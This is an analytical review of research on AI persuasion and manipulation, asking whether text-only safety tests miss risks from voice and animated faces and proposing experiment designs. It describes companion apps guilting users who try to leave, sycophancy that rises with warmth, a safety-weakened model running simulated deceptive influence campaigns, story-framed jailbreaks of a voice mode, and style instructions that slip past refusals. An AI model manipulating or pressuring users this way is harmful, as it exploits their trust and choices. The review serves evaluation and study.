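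The best evidence that familiarity adds little to persuasion comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans an assistant with text and voice features. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant began arguing against some people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation in another group.

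The hidden arguments were rare and short, and 40% of the people meant to receive them never did. Even among those who heard at least one because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The estimated effect was larger among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand than among those who hadn't (0.060 against 0.021), but this difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.38). People had the open conversation with a separate chatbot inside a survey, so the experiment doesn't show whether a familiar assistant that argued openly would be more persuasive than an unfamiliar one.

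Trusting an assistant that plans trips is also different from being attached to one. Daily conversation offers few chances to influence someone's political views, but a person who confides in an AI companion about money or family gives it frequent chances to influence personal decisions.

Some companion apps already try to influence one such decision, whether to stop talking. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six apps answered users' goodbyes with manipulative tactics such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or language about physically holding the user back. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that such replies increased engagement in a test on 1,161 people, after a typed conversation of up to 15 minutes. The participants had only just met the companion, so the tactics worked without weeks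 of attachment.

Warmth may also make a system more likely to agree with its users. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at a very cold setting to 89% at a very warm one. A very warm companion might mostly entrench what its user already believes. A study that measured only whether users changed their minds would miss this influence.

Kirk and colleagues came close to testing whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. Half of their participants discussed British policy with a model that argued for a proposal, and rated their support for it before and after each conversation. The main results cover attachment and wellbeing, but not whether warm models changed that support more.

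A voice version could randomly give people a warm or neutral voice for a month and measure their attachment. It could then deliver the same recorded suggestion to each person in either the familiar voice or a new one. Measuring attachment and persuasion without the random assignment would not be enough, because people who attach easily may also be easy to persuade. In an invented example, the suggestion moves opinions by these amounts on a 100-point scale:

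| Voice during the month | Suggestion in the familiar voice | Suggestion in a new voice |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 12 | 8 |
| Neutral | 9 | 8 |

Familiarity adds 4 points for the warm voice and 1 for the neutral voice, so the extra influence from a month of warmth is 3 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15 after adjusting for people's first answers, detecting those 3 points 80% of the time would take about 780 people in each of the four groups. That is about 3,120 people in total, more than three times as many as finished the ChatGPT trial. The true effect might also be larger than the measured one, because some of people's attachment to the familiar voice could carry over to the new one. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that people's feelings about their own AI companions carried over to a generic chatbot.

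The study would need to record what people did as well as what they thought, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that the two did not change together. It would also need to include some poor but harmless suggestions. If attached listeners followed good advice more often and still rejected the bad, their trust would be helping them, but if they followed both more often, attachment would be weakening their judgement.

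## What text-only tests leave out

Before releasing a new model, some leading AI developers test whether it could manipulate people, and they run nearly all of these tests in text. A company could therefore offer a voice companion for nightly use based on experiments in which a model exchanged typed messages with strangers for 15 minutes.

A test that leaves out voice is incomplete, but it doesn't necessarily underestimate the risk. It does if, when speaking, a model manipulates people more often, changes their minds more, or reaches people who would never have typed to it. Any one of these could be true without the others.

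### What the largest text experiments measure

Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest experiments on manipulation specifically, rather than persuasion in general. They asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to make a choice about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read the slanted information cards described earlier. The rest chatted by text with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while the model pursued a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a riskier fund. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques on half of these people. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

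Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other people, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency, and making people doubt either their surroundings or their own perception. It found at least one of these in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had manipulative instructions, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the goal. On policy questions, however, the manipulative instructions did not measurably help Gemini change opinions or collect signatures for a petition. In finance and health they helped on one measure each, making investors more likely to strengthen a view they already leaned towards and supplement buyers more likely to switch sides.

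People changed their opinions less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned others. This doesn't show that appeals to fear backfire, because a model may use them when someone is already resisting. Fear and urgency are easy to convey by voice, but these results give no reason to assume that adding more of them would increase influence.

General research on persuasion suggests that facts are especially persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults exchanged typed messages with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values shifted opinions less than simply telling it to be persuasive. Each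 additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in opinion, and using information about the individual added less than 1 point.

In their later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The systems made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited them to the short, slow replies described earlier. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were largely unable to tell them apart. Persuading people with factual claims is therefore not always rational persuasion. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes, some of them false, has little chance to check them.

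Neither group says its results apply to speech. Akbulut and colleagues list audio and video as subjects for future research, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that people might be more or less persuasive when they talk aloud or face to face.

### What developers test before release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation among the ways people could misuse a model, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names it as one of four areas where severe harm is most likely. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its model testing on the method that Akbulut and colleagues used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also report manipulation tests, but neither set of tests used human participants.

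| Model | Test of manipulation | On the receiving end | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Conversations about policy, money and health | 10,101 people, including a control group | Typed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Simulated social media campaigns | Users played by Claude | Text |
| Grok 4.20 | A game of getting an opponent to say a codeword | Grok 3 Mini, another AI model | Text |
| GPT-Live-1 | Probing by testers, with no persuasion experiment | Testers | Mainly speech |

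Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with weakened safety training on two campaigns, each lasting several simulated weeks. The model had to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate in one and inflame divisions within a country in the other. It opened accounts, posted messages and dealt with bans. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had judged to be well below the level needed for an autonomous operation. Mythos 5.1's scores were within the range for Anthropic's higher tier of manipulation risk, which describes a model that can run a deceptive campaign with less than 10% human oversight, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs for the long term.

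Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the model had come close to the maximum score and partly because only tests with people can show whether they come to trust a model or keep a new belief. The released version refused both tasks. Claude produces only text, so a text test suits the model itself, but another company can connect it to a synthetic voice. Anthropic has continued to cover this risk, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on malicious influence campaigns in the safety document for the next version.

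In the game xAI used, a model has up to 15 turns to get its opponent to say a secret word, without saying the word itself or letting the opponent guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the time, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI calls this a particularly simple test of manipulation and concludes from the low score that the model poses no significant risk of advanced persuasion. This inference is weak because nobody in the game changes an opinion or makes a decision. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, Grok 4.20 was also one of the six models whose combined results beat every group of human persuaders.

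Outside researchers have written tests too. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) measured whether models would try to persuade someone of something extreme, such as joining a violent movement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never did, but Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request, even though the researchers used no tricks to get around its safeguards. Text-only tests can therefore reveal a serious problem of this kind, even if they miss whatever voice adds.

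In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models each hold 1,000 short conversations with a user played by GPT-4o, which also scored the use of 15 manipulative strategies. Emotional blackmail was most strongly linked with the simulated user giving in, and false urgency was fairly strongly linked. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with people, guilt and fear showed the opposite pattern. The two studies defined their techniques differently, and neither varied them one at a time. Still, the contrast is a reason to avoid using a language model in place of a human listener, because the model may give in to pressure that people resist.

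### The GPT-Live safety tests

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live is the most relevant safety document for a voice product, because the company wrote new tests around how people use voice. One set used recordings from users who had agreed to share them. For the other, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table shows some of the scores, where 1 would be a perfect result:

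| Subject | Real prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 did at least as well as the older system on every measure except emotional reliance with real prompts. OpenAI calls the drop in that score slight and says it wasn't statistically significant. But if the scores are the share of acceptable responses, unacceptable ones rose from 12% to 18%, or by half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts. If there were 200, and the two models' results were independent, the plausible range for the change in score would run from a 13-point fall to a 1-point rise. The result is therefore compatible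 with both no change and a substantial decline.

OpenAI chose the real prompts partly because Advanced Voice Mode had handled them badly. This favours the newer model, since a different model would probably avoid some of those mistakes even if it were no safer overall. The newer model's score for emotional reliance fell despite this advantage, which makes the fall more worrying.

The model's results on emotional reliance improved sharply with synthetic prompts, so it seems to have learned to handle clear cases. Real users' prompts are often more ambiguous, come after longer conversations, or include repeated attempts to steer the model. OpenAI warns that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to ordinary use. Reliance usually develops gradually, so real users' prompts are probably a better guide to it.

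It is unclear how much these tests measured tone. For the test with real recordings, OpenAI describes transcribing the audio, then generating the model's response, then evaluating that response. GPT-Live may have received the original recording, with the transcript used only for grading, or it may have received the transcript, in which case a user's shaking voice could not have influenced the answer. The synthetic prompts did reach the model as sound, but OpenAI doesn't report whether it made any of them sound distressed, and text written to illustrate a policy may sound little like a person in difficulty.

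OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the graders heard the responses or read them. If they only read transcripts, a sensible sentence spoken in a clingy or seductive tone would have passed. The card's term "voice-native" describes the source of the prompts, so it doesn't show how the replies were graded.

Internal and external testers also probed the models directly, with the system-level safeguards turned off. They covered "scams and manipulation", among other subjects, and OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes. OpenAI gives no scores for this work and doesn't explain whether the testers checked if the models manipulate users, help users manipulate others, or both. The distinction matters because a model could refuse to write a script for a fraudulent call and still pressure a lonely user to keep talking.

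OpenAI reports no experiment on whether GPT-Live changes people's opinions or decisions. When it released GPT-4o, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk. It removed the category in April 2025, saying it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave and how customers use them. The three categories it now tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI concluded that GPT-Live could not plausibly reach a high level of risk in any of these three without help from the models it delegates to, but that conclusion does not cover persuasion.

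### What a transcript hides

The simplest argument that text tests underestimate the risk is that transcripts leave out tone, which can convey several of the techniques that Akbulut and colleagues counted. For example, tone of voice can add false urgency to "The offer is open until Friday", and a sigh can make "That's fine, you can go" a guilt trip.

Transcripts can also make speech seem more manipulative than it was. "You'd be crazy to wait" looks like pressure in writing but could be an obvious joke aloud. A warm expression made a mother's criticism seem more positive in the experiment by Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, and a gentle voice might do the same to a sentence that a judge would mark as shaming. Still, a voice model that says exactly what a text model writes can add pressure that doesn't appear in a transcript, so a text score of 8.8% is not an upper limit for speech.

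This argument is convincing about how often a model uses manipulative techniques, but much less so about how much people change in response. Tone alone has had small effects on opinions in experiments with human speakers, and manipulative wording made little difference to the outcome on policy questions. The effect could be larger for quick decisions made under stress, which none of these experiments tested.

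### Whether refusals carry over to speech

A model that has learned to refuse a written request might accept the same request when it is spoken. Developers train refusals largely on written examples, and speech differs from text in having hesitations, accents and background noise. In 2024, Xinyue Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's voice mode refused most forbidden requests when they asked directly, but putting the requests inside a fictional story raised the success rate from about 3% to 78%. The refusals had carried over to speech for direct requests. Stories also get round refusals in text, so this result doesn't show that voice was weaker than text.

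In the GPT-Live scores, Advanced Voice Mode did poorly on many of the synthetic prompts and GPT-Live-1 did well, which suggests that developers can fix gaps in a voice model's training once they look for them. But OpenAI didn't give the same prompts to a text model, so the scores can't show whether Advanced Voice Mode did poorly because the prompts were spoken or because it was an older system.

Operators can get around a refusal more simply by asking for something that doesn't sound harmful. A model may refuse to "frighten customers into buying insurance", but it has no obvious reason to refuse an instruction to speak quickly, sound concerned and leave few pauses, since an emergency helpline could give similar instructions. The harm comes from combining this style with a sales script, which may itself be accurate. A text-only test can't detect the combination because there is no speech for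 the style to affect.

It is plausible but unproven that refusals transfer poorly to speech. There is better reason to worry about style instructions, because an operator can use them even when the model's refusals work properly.

### Missing sensors and familiar voices

Text experiments also leave out what a system could learn from a listener's voice, face or pulse. Wei and colleagues' small experiment didn't establish that accurate sensing makes a system more persuasive, so it is too early to raise a risk estimate much on that basis.

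A cloned voice can exploit a listener's trust in someone they know, and an experiment with an anonymous chatbot could not capture that effect. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments typed to strangers and did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The researchers point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already trust.

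A text test therefore probably misses a large effect here, but only for systems that can imitate someone. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-Live already followed company policy on voice cloning and impersonation before any additional fixes. The missing evidence matters more for services that sell cloned voices and for models that people run on their own computers. People can also impersonate someone in text, as in the message that began the fraud against Fideuram.

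### Reasons to think text is more persuasive

Speech delivers facts more slowly than text, and the resulting loss of persuasion can be roughly estimated. In a typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI systems wrote about 1,900 words (6.5 replies of 294 words) and made about 37 checkable claims, one for every 52 words. The spoken conversations about feminism ran at 126 words a minute, counting both speakers. At that pace, a spoken conversation lasting 14 minutes, the median for the typed ones, would contain about 1,760 words. If the AI spoke between half and two-thirds of them, it could make 17 to 23 claims at the same rate per word.

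Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues plotted it, cutting them to between 17 and 23 would reduce the effect by 2 to 3 points out of about 14. The loss could be smaller, because the AI packed its claims more tightly when it had to be brief, making one about every 29 words. It could be larger if people remember less of what they hear than of what they read. On this estimate, speaking would make an AI system that relies on facts less persuasive, but still more persuasive than the debaters were in text.

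That estimate assumes the voice adds nothing. The effects of tone found so far are small, about as large as the loss or somewhat smaller, so the two could nearly cancel out. Text would then be a reasonable guide to the average effect of a spoken conversation about policy, even though speech and text would persuade in different ways.

OpenAI's two risk ratings for GPT-4o aren't comparable, as explained earlier, so they don't show that voice is less persuasive than text. Comparisons with human persuaders are also affected by how fast people type. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to type a 54-word reply that they could have said aloud in a little over 20. Speaking removes most of that delay for a person, while the AI has to slow down. An AI system might therefore lose its lead over humans when it speaks, even if it is almost as persuasive as it was in text. A developer that used human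 performance as its threshold could then record a lower risk simply because people talk faster than they type.

Early results also become outdated quickly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found a 3.5-point difference in persuasiveness between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, apparently due to changes in how OpenAI had trained them. That difference is larger than the estimated loss in persuasiveness from speaking instead of typing. A 2024 result for one voice model, whether positive or negative, is therefore weak evidence about its successors.

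The evidence from video is better. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video added little to a transcript's effect on political attitudes, and the canvassers who listened carefully on video calls were no more persuasive than those who didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues cite both results as reasons not to expect too much from richer forms of communication. Both results come from large, careful experiments and count against any claim that a face or a voice transforms political persuasion. They are weaker evidence about how people respond to a caller who asks for money immediately, because the experiments measured attitudes to public issues and used human speakers.

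Text-only tests may overestimate some risks outside the laboratory, even though they leave out whatever a voice adds. Developers remove a model's safeguards or instruct it to manipulate, then test it on paid participants or on simulated users who can't leave the conversation. In ordinary life, most people wouldn't spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues found almost no effect when an everyday assistant introduced political arguments during eight weeks of normal use.

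### Effect per conversation and people reached

All of these comparisons concern single conversations, but a system's total influence also depends on how many people talk to it and how often. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in reach than in persuasiveness, so reach can matter more for mass persuasion.

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people type to an assistant that shifts their opinions by 12 points on average. The company then adds a voice mode that shifts its users' opinions by an average of 10 points. Of the original users, 20,000 switch to voice, and 50,000 people who would never have typed start talking to the assistant. The total shift rises by 38%, from 1.2 million points to 1.66 million, even though voice is less persuasive on average than text. Voice reduces the assistant's influence on the people who switched, but the newcomers would otherwise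 not have used it, so their full 10 points count as added influence.

Text probably still reaches more people than voice does. Political campaigns send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and many people ignore calls from numbers they don't know. Voice matters less for the size of its audience than for the people it adds, including young children, people who can't read easily, blind people who find typing slow, and anyone who is driving or cooking.

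Few children or people with limited literacy could take part in an experiment that requires reading and typing for a quarter of an hour, so the text results may not apply to them. Even among people who could take part, Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Children and people with limited literacy could differ from typical online participants by at least as much, in either direction.

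Voice could also increase how often people have such conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on charitable donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Someone who wanted lasting influence would probably need to repeat the conversation, and an assistant that people talk to every day offers more chances to do that. Researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. To estimate the total effect, they would also need to know how many people use voice, for how long, and what those people would have done without it. Only the companies that run these services can measure this at scale.

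## How to test a voice or a face for manipulation

Researchers could turn the savings example into a matched-words experiment to measure what a voice or a face adds to an AI system's influence. Each participant gets a £2 bonus in a pretend savings account and rates, from 0 to 100, how good an idea it would be to move the money to a second account. Most participants then get a 300-word script that recommends moving it. Everyone rates the idea again and decides what to do with the bonus.

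The script never changes, and chance decides the form in which each person gets it:

| Group | What people get | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A recording about something else | – | – |
| Text | The script on a screen | Control | The effect of the words |
| Flat speech | The script in a level synthetic voice | Text | Hearing instead of reading |
| Expressive speech | The same voice, sounding worried and urgent | Flat speech | Tone |
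| Expressive speech with a face | The same recording with an animated speaker | Expressive speech | The face |

These groups would separate the effect of the voice from that of the face, which Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn couldn't do when they compared talking avatars with a typed chatbot. Text and flat speech are harder to compare, because readers can finish early or reread a line. Showing the text at the pace of the recording would remove that difference. A moving face also gives people something to look at, whatever its expression, so a sixth group could see the same face held still.

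### Making the recordings

The flat and expressive recordings have to differ only in tone. For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of fraudulent phone calls, researchers wrote each "uh", "um" and brief pause into the script so that human and AI voices hesitated in the same places. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) raises the problem that if each condition has only one voice, listeners may be reacting to that speaker's quirks. Having ten voices each read the script both flatly and expressively would reduce this risk.

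Recordings may also lack the qualities researchers intended. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, designed synthetic Mandarin voices to sound authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain, in normal and exaggerated versions. The urgent voice was supposed to be loud, but by their own measurements its exaggerated version was 6.5 decibels quieter than the neutral voice. The friendly voice was supposed to be slightly high-pitched, but its normal version was lower than the neutral one. In a listening check, 24 people picked the intended style from six options 72% of the time, but they could tell normal from exaggerated versions only 56% of the time, little better than guessing.

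In the main experiment, 36 people shopped and answered questions on a website. An authoritative voice raised the share of choices that went to a promoted product from 2.9% to 61.7%. This effect is far larger than the other effects of tone described so far, but it is hard to rely on because the sample was small and almost nobody chose the product to begin with. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the texts slightly to suit the voices, so the words weren't strictly matched.

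### Adding live conversation

A recording can't answer questions, so the test also needs groups that talk with the system, although researchers can't keep the wording the same in every conversation.

*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes software for live tests of this kind. The software adds an animated character to a commercial voice assistant and moves the character's mouth in time with the assistant's speech. Researchers can randomly assign people to see a moving character, a still one or none. Hamada and Gu haven't yet tested whether the character influences anyone. They point out that such an experiment measures the character's total effect, including any influence that comes from changes in what the person and the assistant say to each other.

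A company deciding whether to add a face to its product needs to know the face's total effect, because its customers will have live conversations. To find out whether the face itself persuades, Hamada and Gu recommend playing the same recorded audio to everyone. Adjusting the live results for how interesting each conversation was would not work. If the face makes dull conversations interesting, people who reported an interesting conversation without a face would be more likely to have already cared about savings than those who reported one with a face, so the groups would no longer be comparable.

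With a cascaded system, researchers can change the synthetic voice without changing the language model's instructions, so any systematic difference in wording must come from how listeners react to the voice. But a speech-to-speech model told to sound worried may also choose more worried words from its first sentence.

### How many people the test needs

The sample size depends on the smallest difference that researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

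n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. SD is the standard deviation of the ratings, again assumed to be 15 points after adjusting for people's first answers. For a 1-point difference, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 1, or about 3,530.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Total for five groups |
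|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,530 | 17,600 |
| 2 points | 880 | 4,400 |
| 4 points | 220 | 1,100 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. With 24 people per group, the size of the audio group in Moore and colleagues' experiment, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, which is larger than the whole effect of a typed conversation with GPT-4o.

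The five groups also allow three comparisons between neighbouring forms of delivery, and each could produce a false alarm. Splitting the 5% risk of a false alarm among the three raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39. Detecting a 2-point difference then requires nearly 1,200 per group instead of 880.

### Whether tone helps manipulation more than honesty

An expressive voice is a greater concern if it helps bad advice more than good advice. To test this, researchers need an honest script that gives a true reason to move the bonus, such as a higher interest rate, and a manipulative one that invents a deadline. Half the people who get each script would hear it in a flat voice and the other half in an expressive one.

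*What's the Difference?* (2026) uses a similar design for medical advice. Participants choose a diagnosis and then hear an AI recommendation that either confirms or contradicts it, in a human-like or machine-like voice. Each person goes through all four combinations. This requires fewer participants than separate groups would, but it may draw their attention to the voice.

The researchers are now looking for an interaction, which is a difference between two differences. In an invented example, expressive speech adds 2.5 points to the manipulative script and 1.5 to the honest one. The average gain is 2 points, and the gain is 1 point larger for the manipulative script. Detecting the average gain would take about 1,760 people in total, but detecting the 1-point difference would take about 28,200.

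*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains this ratio. With the same number of people, the estimate of the interaction has twice the random error of the estimate of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, its random error is four times as large relative to its size. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people to make up for this.

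The ratio isn't always 16, because the required sample depends on the shape of the interaction, as *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains. If the expressive voice added 2 points to the manipulative script and took 2 points from the honest one, the interaction would be 4 points and 1,760 people would be enough. But it is at least as plausible that the voice would help both scripts, and the manipulative one slightly more, and few research groups could pay for a sample large enough to detect that difference.

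### What to measure

Belief is the easiest outcome to measure, but the order of the questions can affect the result. If people explain their view before they first rate it, explaining it may change how sure they are. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, checks for this by having some people rate their view before explaining it and others after.

The test should also record behaviour, because a change in someone's rating may be a poor guide to what they do. In the two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 British adults had text conversations with AI models. In most of the conversations, the AI tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. A signature counted only if the person submitted their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in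 the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

The effects on attitudes and behaviour were only weakly correlated. The correlation between the effects on support for the petition and on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Both correlations are very uncertain because there are so few data points. The first is compatible with anything from about −0.47 to 0.55.

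Other results from the same experiments support the separation between attitudes and actions. How much people said they had learned closely tracked the effect on attitudes (r = 0.87 in the first experiment) but not the effect on signing (r = −0.15). Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. In the savings test, a worried voice might therefore get people who already leaned towards the second account to move their money without changing opinions of it. Detecting this could take a larger sample, since distinguishing 45% from 50% on a yes-or-no decision takes about 1,560 people per group.

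To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers have to question participants again later. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later. If a 2-point effect of tone halved over the same period, detecting the remaining effect would take four times as many people as detecting the original one, plus extra recruits to cover dropouts.

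Researchers should also ask whether people noticed the tactic. An open question such as "How did the speaker come across?" has to come before any question that mentions pressure. Comparing the people who noticed with those who didn't would be misleading, because sceptical people may notice more and would have resisted anyway. Warning a randomly chosen half of the participants would be better. One version of *Just the Facts* does this by telling people beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds.

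After the final questions, researchers could explain how they had set the voice and let people reverse their decision. If more people took their money back after the expressive recording than after the flat one, that would suggest the voice had led them to a choice they didn't endorse. Counting these reversals comes closer to measuring manipulation than tracking a shift in ratings does.

### Scoring how often a system manipulates

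The experiment described so far measures efficacy. To measure propensity, researchers have to let the system choose its own delivery and count how often it misleads. They could give it pairs of situations that differ in one fact, such as an account offer that closes tonight and one that stays open all year. A system that sounds equally urgent about both is misleading people about the offer that stays open. Researchers could then repeat the test with an instruction to maximise transfers, to see how much an operator's goals change the system's behaviour.

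Human raters are the natural standard for judging the recordings, but they often disagree. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), two people's scores correlated at 0.60 when they judged whether a voice had followed style instructions, but at only 0.25 when they judged the style of role-play. By the standard formula for combining raters, reaching a reliability of about 0.8 would take the average of three people's scores in the first task and about twelve in the second. Judging whether a tone suits a situation is probably closer to the role-play task.

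Acoustic measures are more consistent but narrower. *Style Amnesia* (2025) uses them for speed and volume, but assesses emotion and accent with trained models checked against human raters. Software can show that a voice sped up by 20% when it mentioned a deadline, but not whether the deadline was real. Similar software can measure how long an avatar holds its gaze or how far its brows draw together. Testers could find out where any pressure comes from by having one group of raters watch the avatar without sound, another listen without the picture, and a third get both.

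### Whether AI models can do the grading

Human listening is slow and expensive, so companies have good reason to want AI graders. Some results are encouraging. In the study of speaking styles, Gemini agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) reports that an automated grader ranked speech systems almost exactly as people did, with rank correlations of 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. But errors on individual clips can cancel out in a ranking, so a grader that ranks systems correctly may still misjudge how often one of them manipulates.

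AI graders do worse when the words vary. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) had models and people decide which of two clips better fitted a description, or whether they tied. People were right 79% of the time and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 62%. On speaking style, Gemini scored 84% when the two clips had the same words but only 37% when the words differed. Guessing would score 33%. People scored about 86% with the same words and 85% with different words. Gemini also picked a winner in most of the ties. A grader like this might fail on live conversations, where the words always differ, even if it works on matched recordings.

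Giving the grader a transcript along with the audio could backfire. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, played models neutrally worded sentences spoken with different emotions. The best model identified the emotion 35% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Adding the transcript raised that model's score to 42% but cut another's from 34% to 20%.

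Loudness can also influence a grader. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* that all five models that compared pairs of clips tended to rate the louder clip as better speech, even when the recordings were otherwise identical. People did too. Three of the models also favoured happy over neutral speech, while people tended to prefer neutral speech. The models' written explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed their rating. These models were judging speech quality, but anyone grading for manipulation should still equalise the volume first and treat the explanations with caution.

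Researchers can check whether a grader uses the sound at all by comparing its verdicts on recordings with its verdicts on transcripts. *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) gives audio graders and transcript graders closely parallel instructions. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, add a third version, a transcript with a written note about the tone. In an invented example, people hear false urgency in 100 clips. A grader flags 20 from the transcripts, 35 from the recordings, and 80 when a note describes the voice as hurried and tense. The recordings add 15 clips to the transcript total and the notes add 60, so the grader gains only 25% as much from the sound as from the notes.

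A model may have picked up the tone even if its figure is low. In seven of eleven tests on four openly available models, Peng and Nuchged could read the tone from the model's internal activity, yet its answers were worse with audio than with the written note.

Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, ran a related test on AI agents that handle phone calls. In one call, a debtor offers forty dollars and says it is all they have until Friday. If the debtor is sobbing, the agent should start a hardship review instead of taking the payment. Only 11 of 23 systems were clearly more responsive to such sounds than a system working from a transcript. Nearly all of their advantage came from calls where the instructions explicitly stated the relevant rule.

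Graders may need equally explicit rules, such as "mark urgency as false if the offer has no deadline". In *ParaS2S* (2025), automated scores based on plain descriptions of tone, such as "reassuring" or "apologetic", matched human judgements better than scores based on emotion labels. An automatic grader that Mangla used to screen recordings agreed with human listeners on only a third of 61 clips, so for now it would be safer to use AI graders to find suspicious clips and have people judge those, along with a random sample of the rest.

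### Consent, debriefing and limits on harm

Researchers often have to hide the purpose of a persuasion test, because people who know it may behave differently. In the petition experiments, the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Participants gave informed consent, the researchers debriefed them afterwards, and a review board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the work. The signatures still went to real campaigns, so debriefing alone couldn't undo everything the conversations had led people to do.

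Participants can also agree in advance to possible deception. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) told the model that each participant had signed a waiver accepting this and would learn the correct answers afterwards, then authorised it to lie. This permission is reasonable in a test of efficacy, but it would spoil a test of propensity, because a model that has it may behave differently from one in ordinary use.

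Debriefing may not fully remove a false belief. Many viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments kept relying on a confession after learning that the video was a deepfake. Researchers should measure beliefs again after the debriefing and correct any that are still false. Measuring an effect after three weeks may also mean leaving people deceived until then. Inventing the savings accounts helps, because a false claim about an account that doesn't exist is unlikely to affect anyone's real money.

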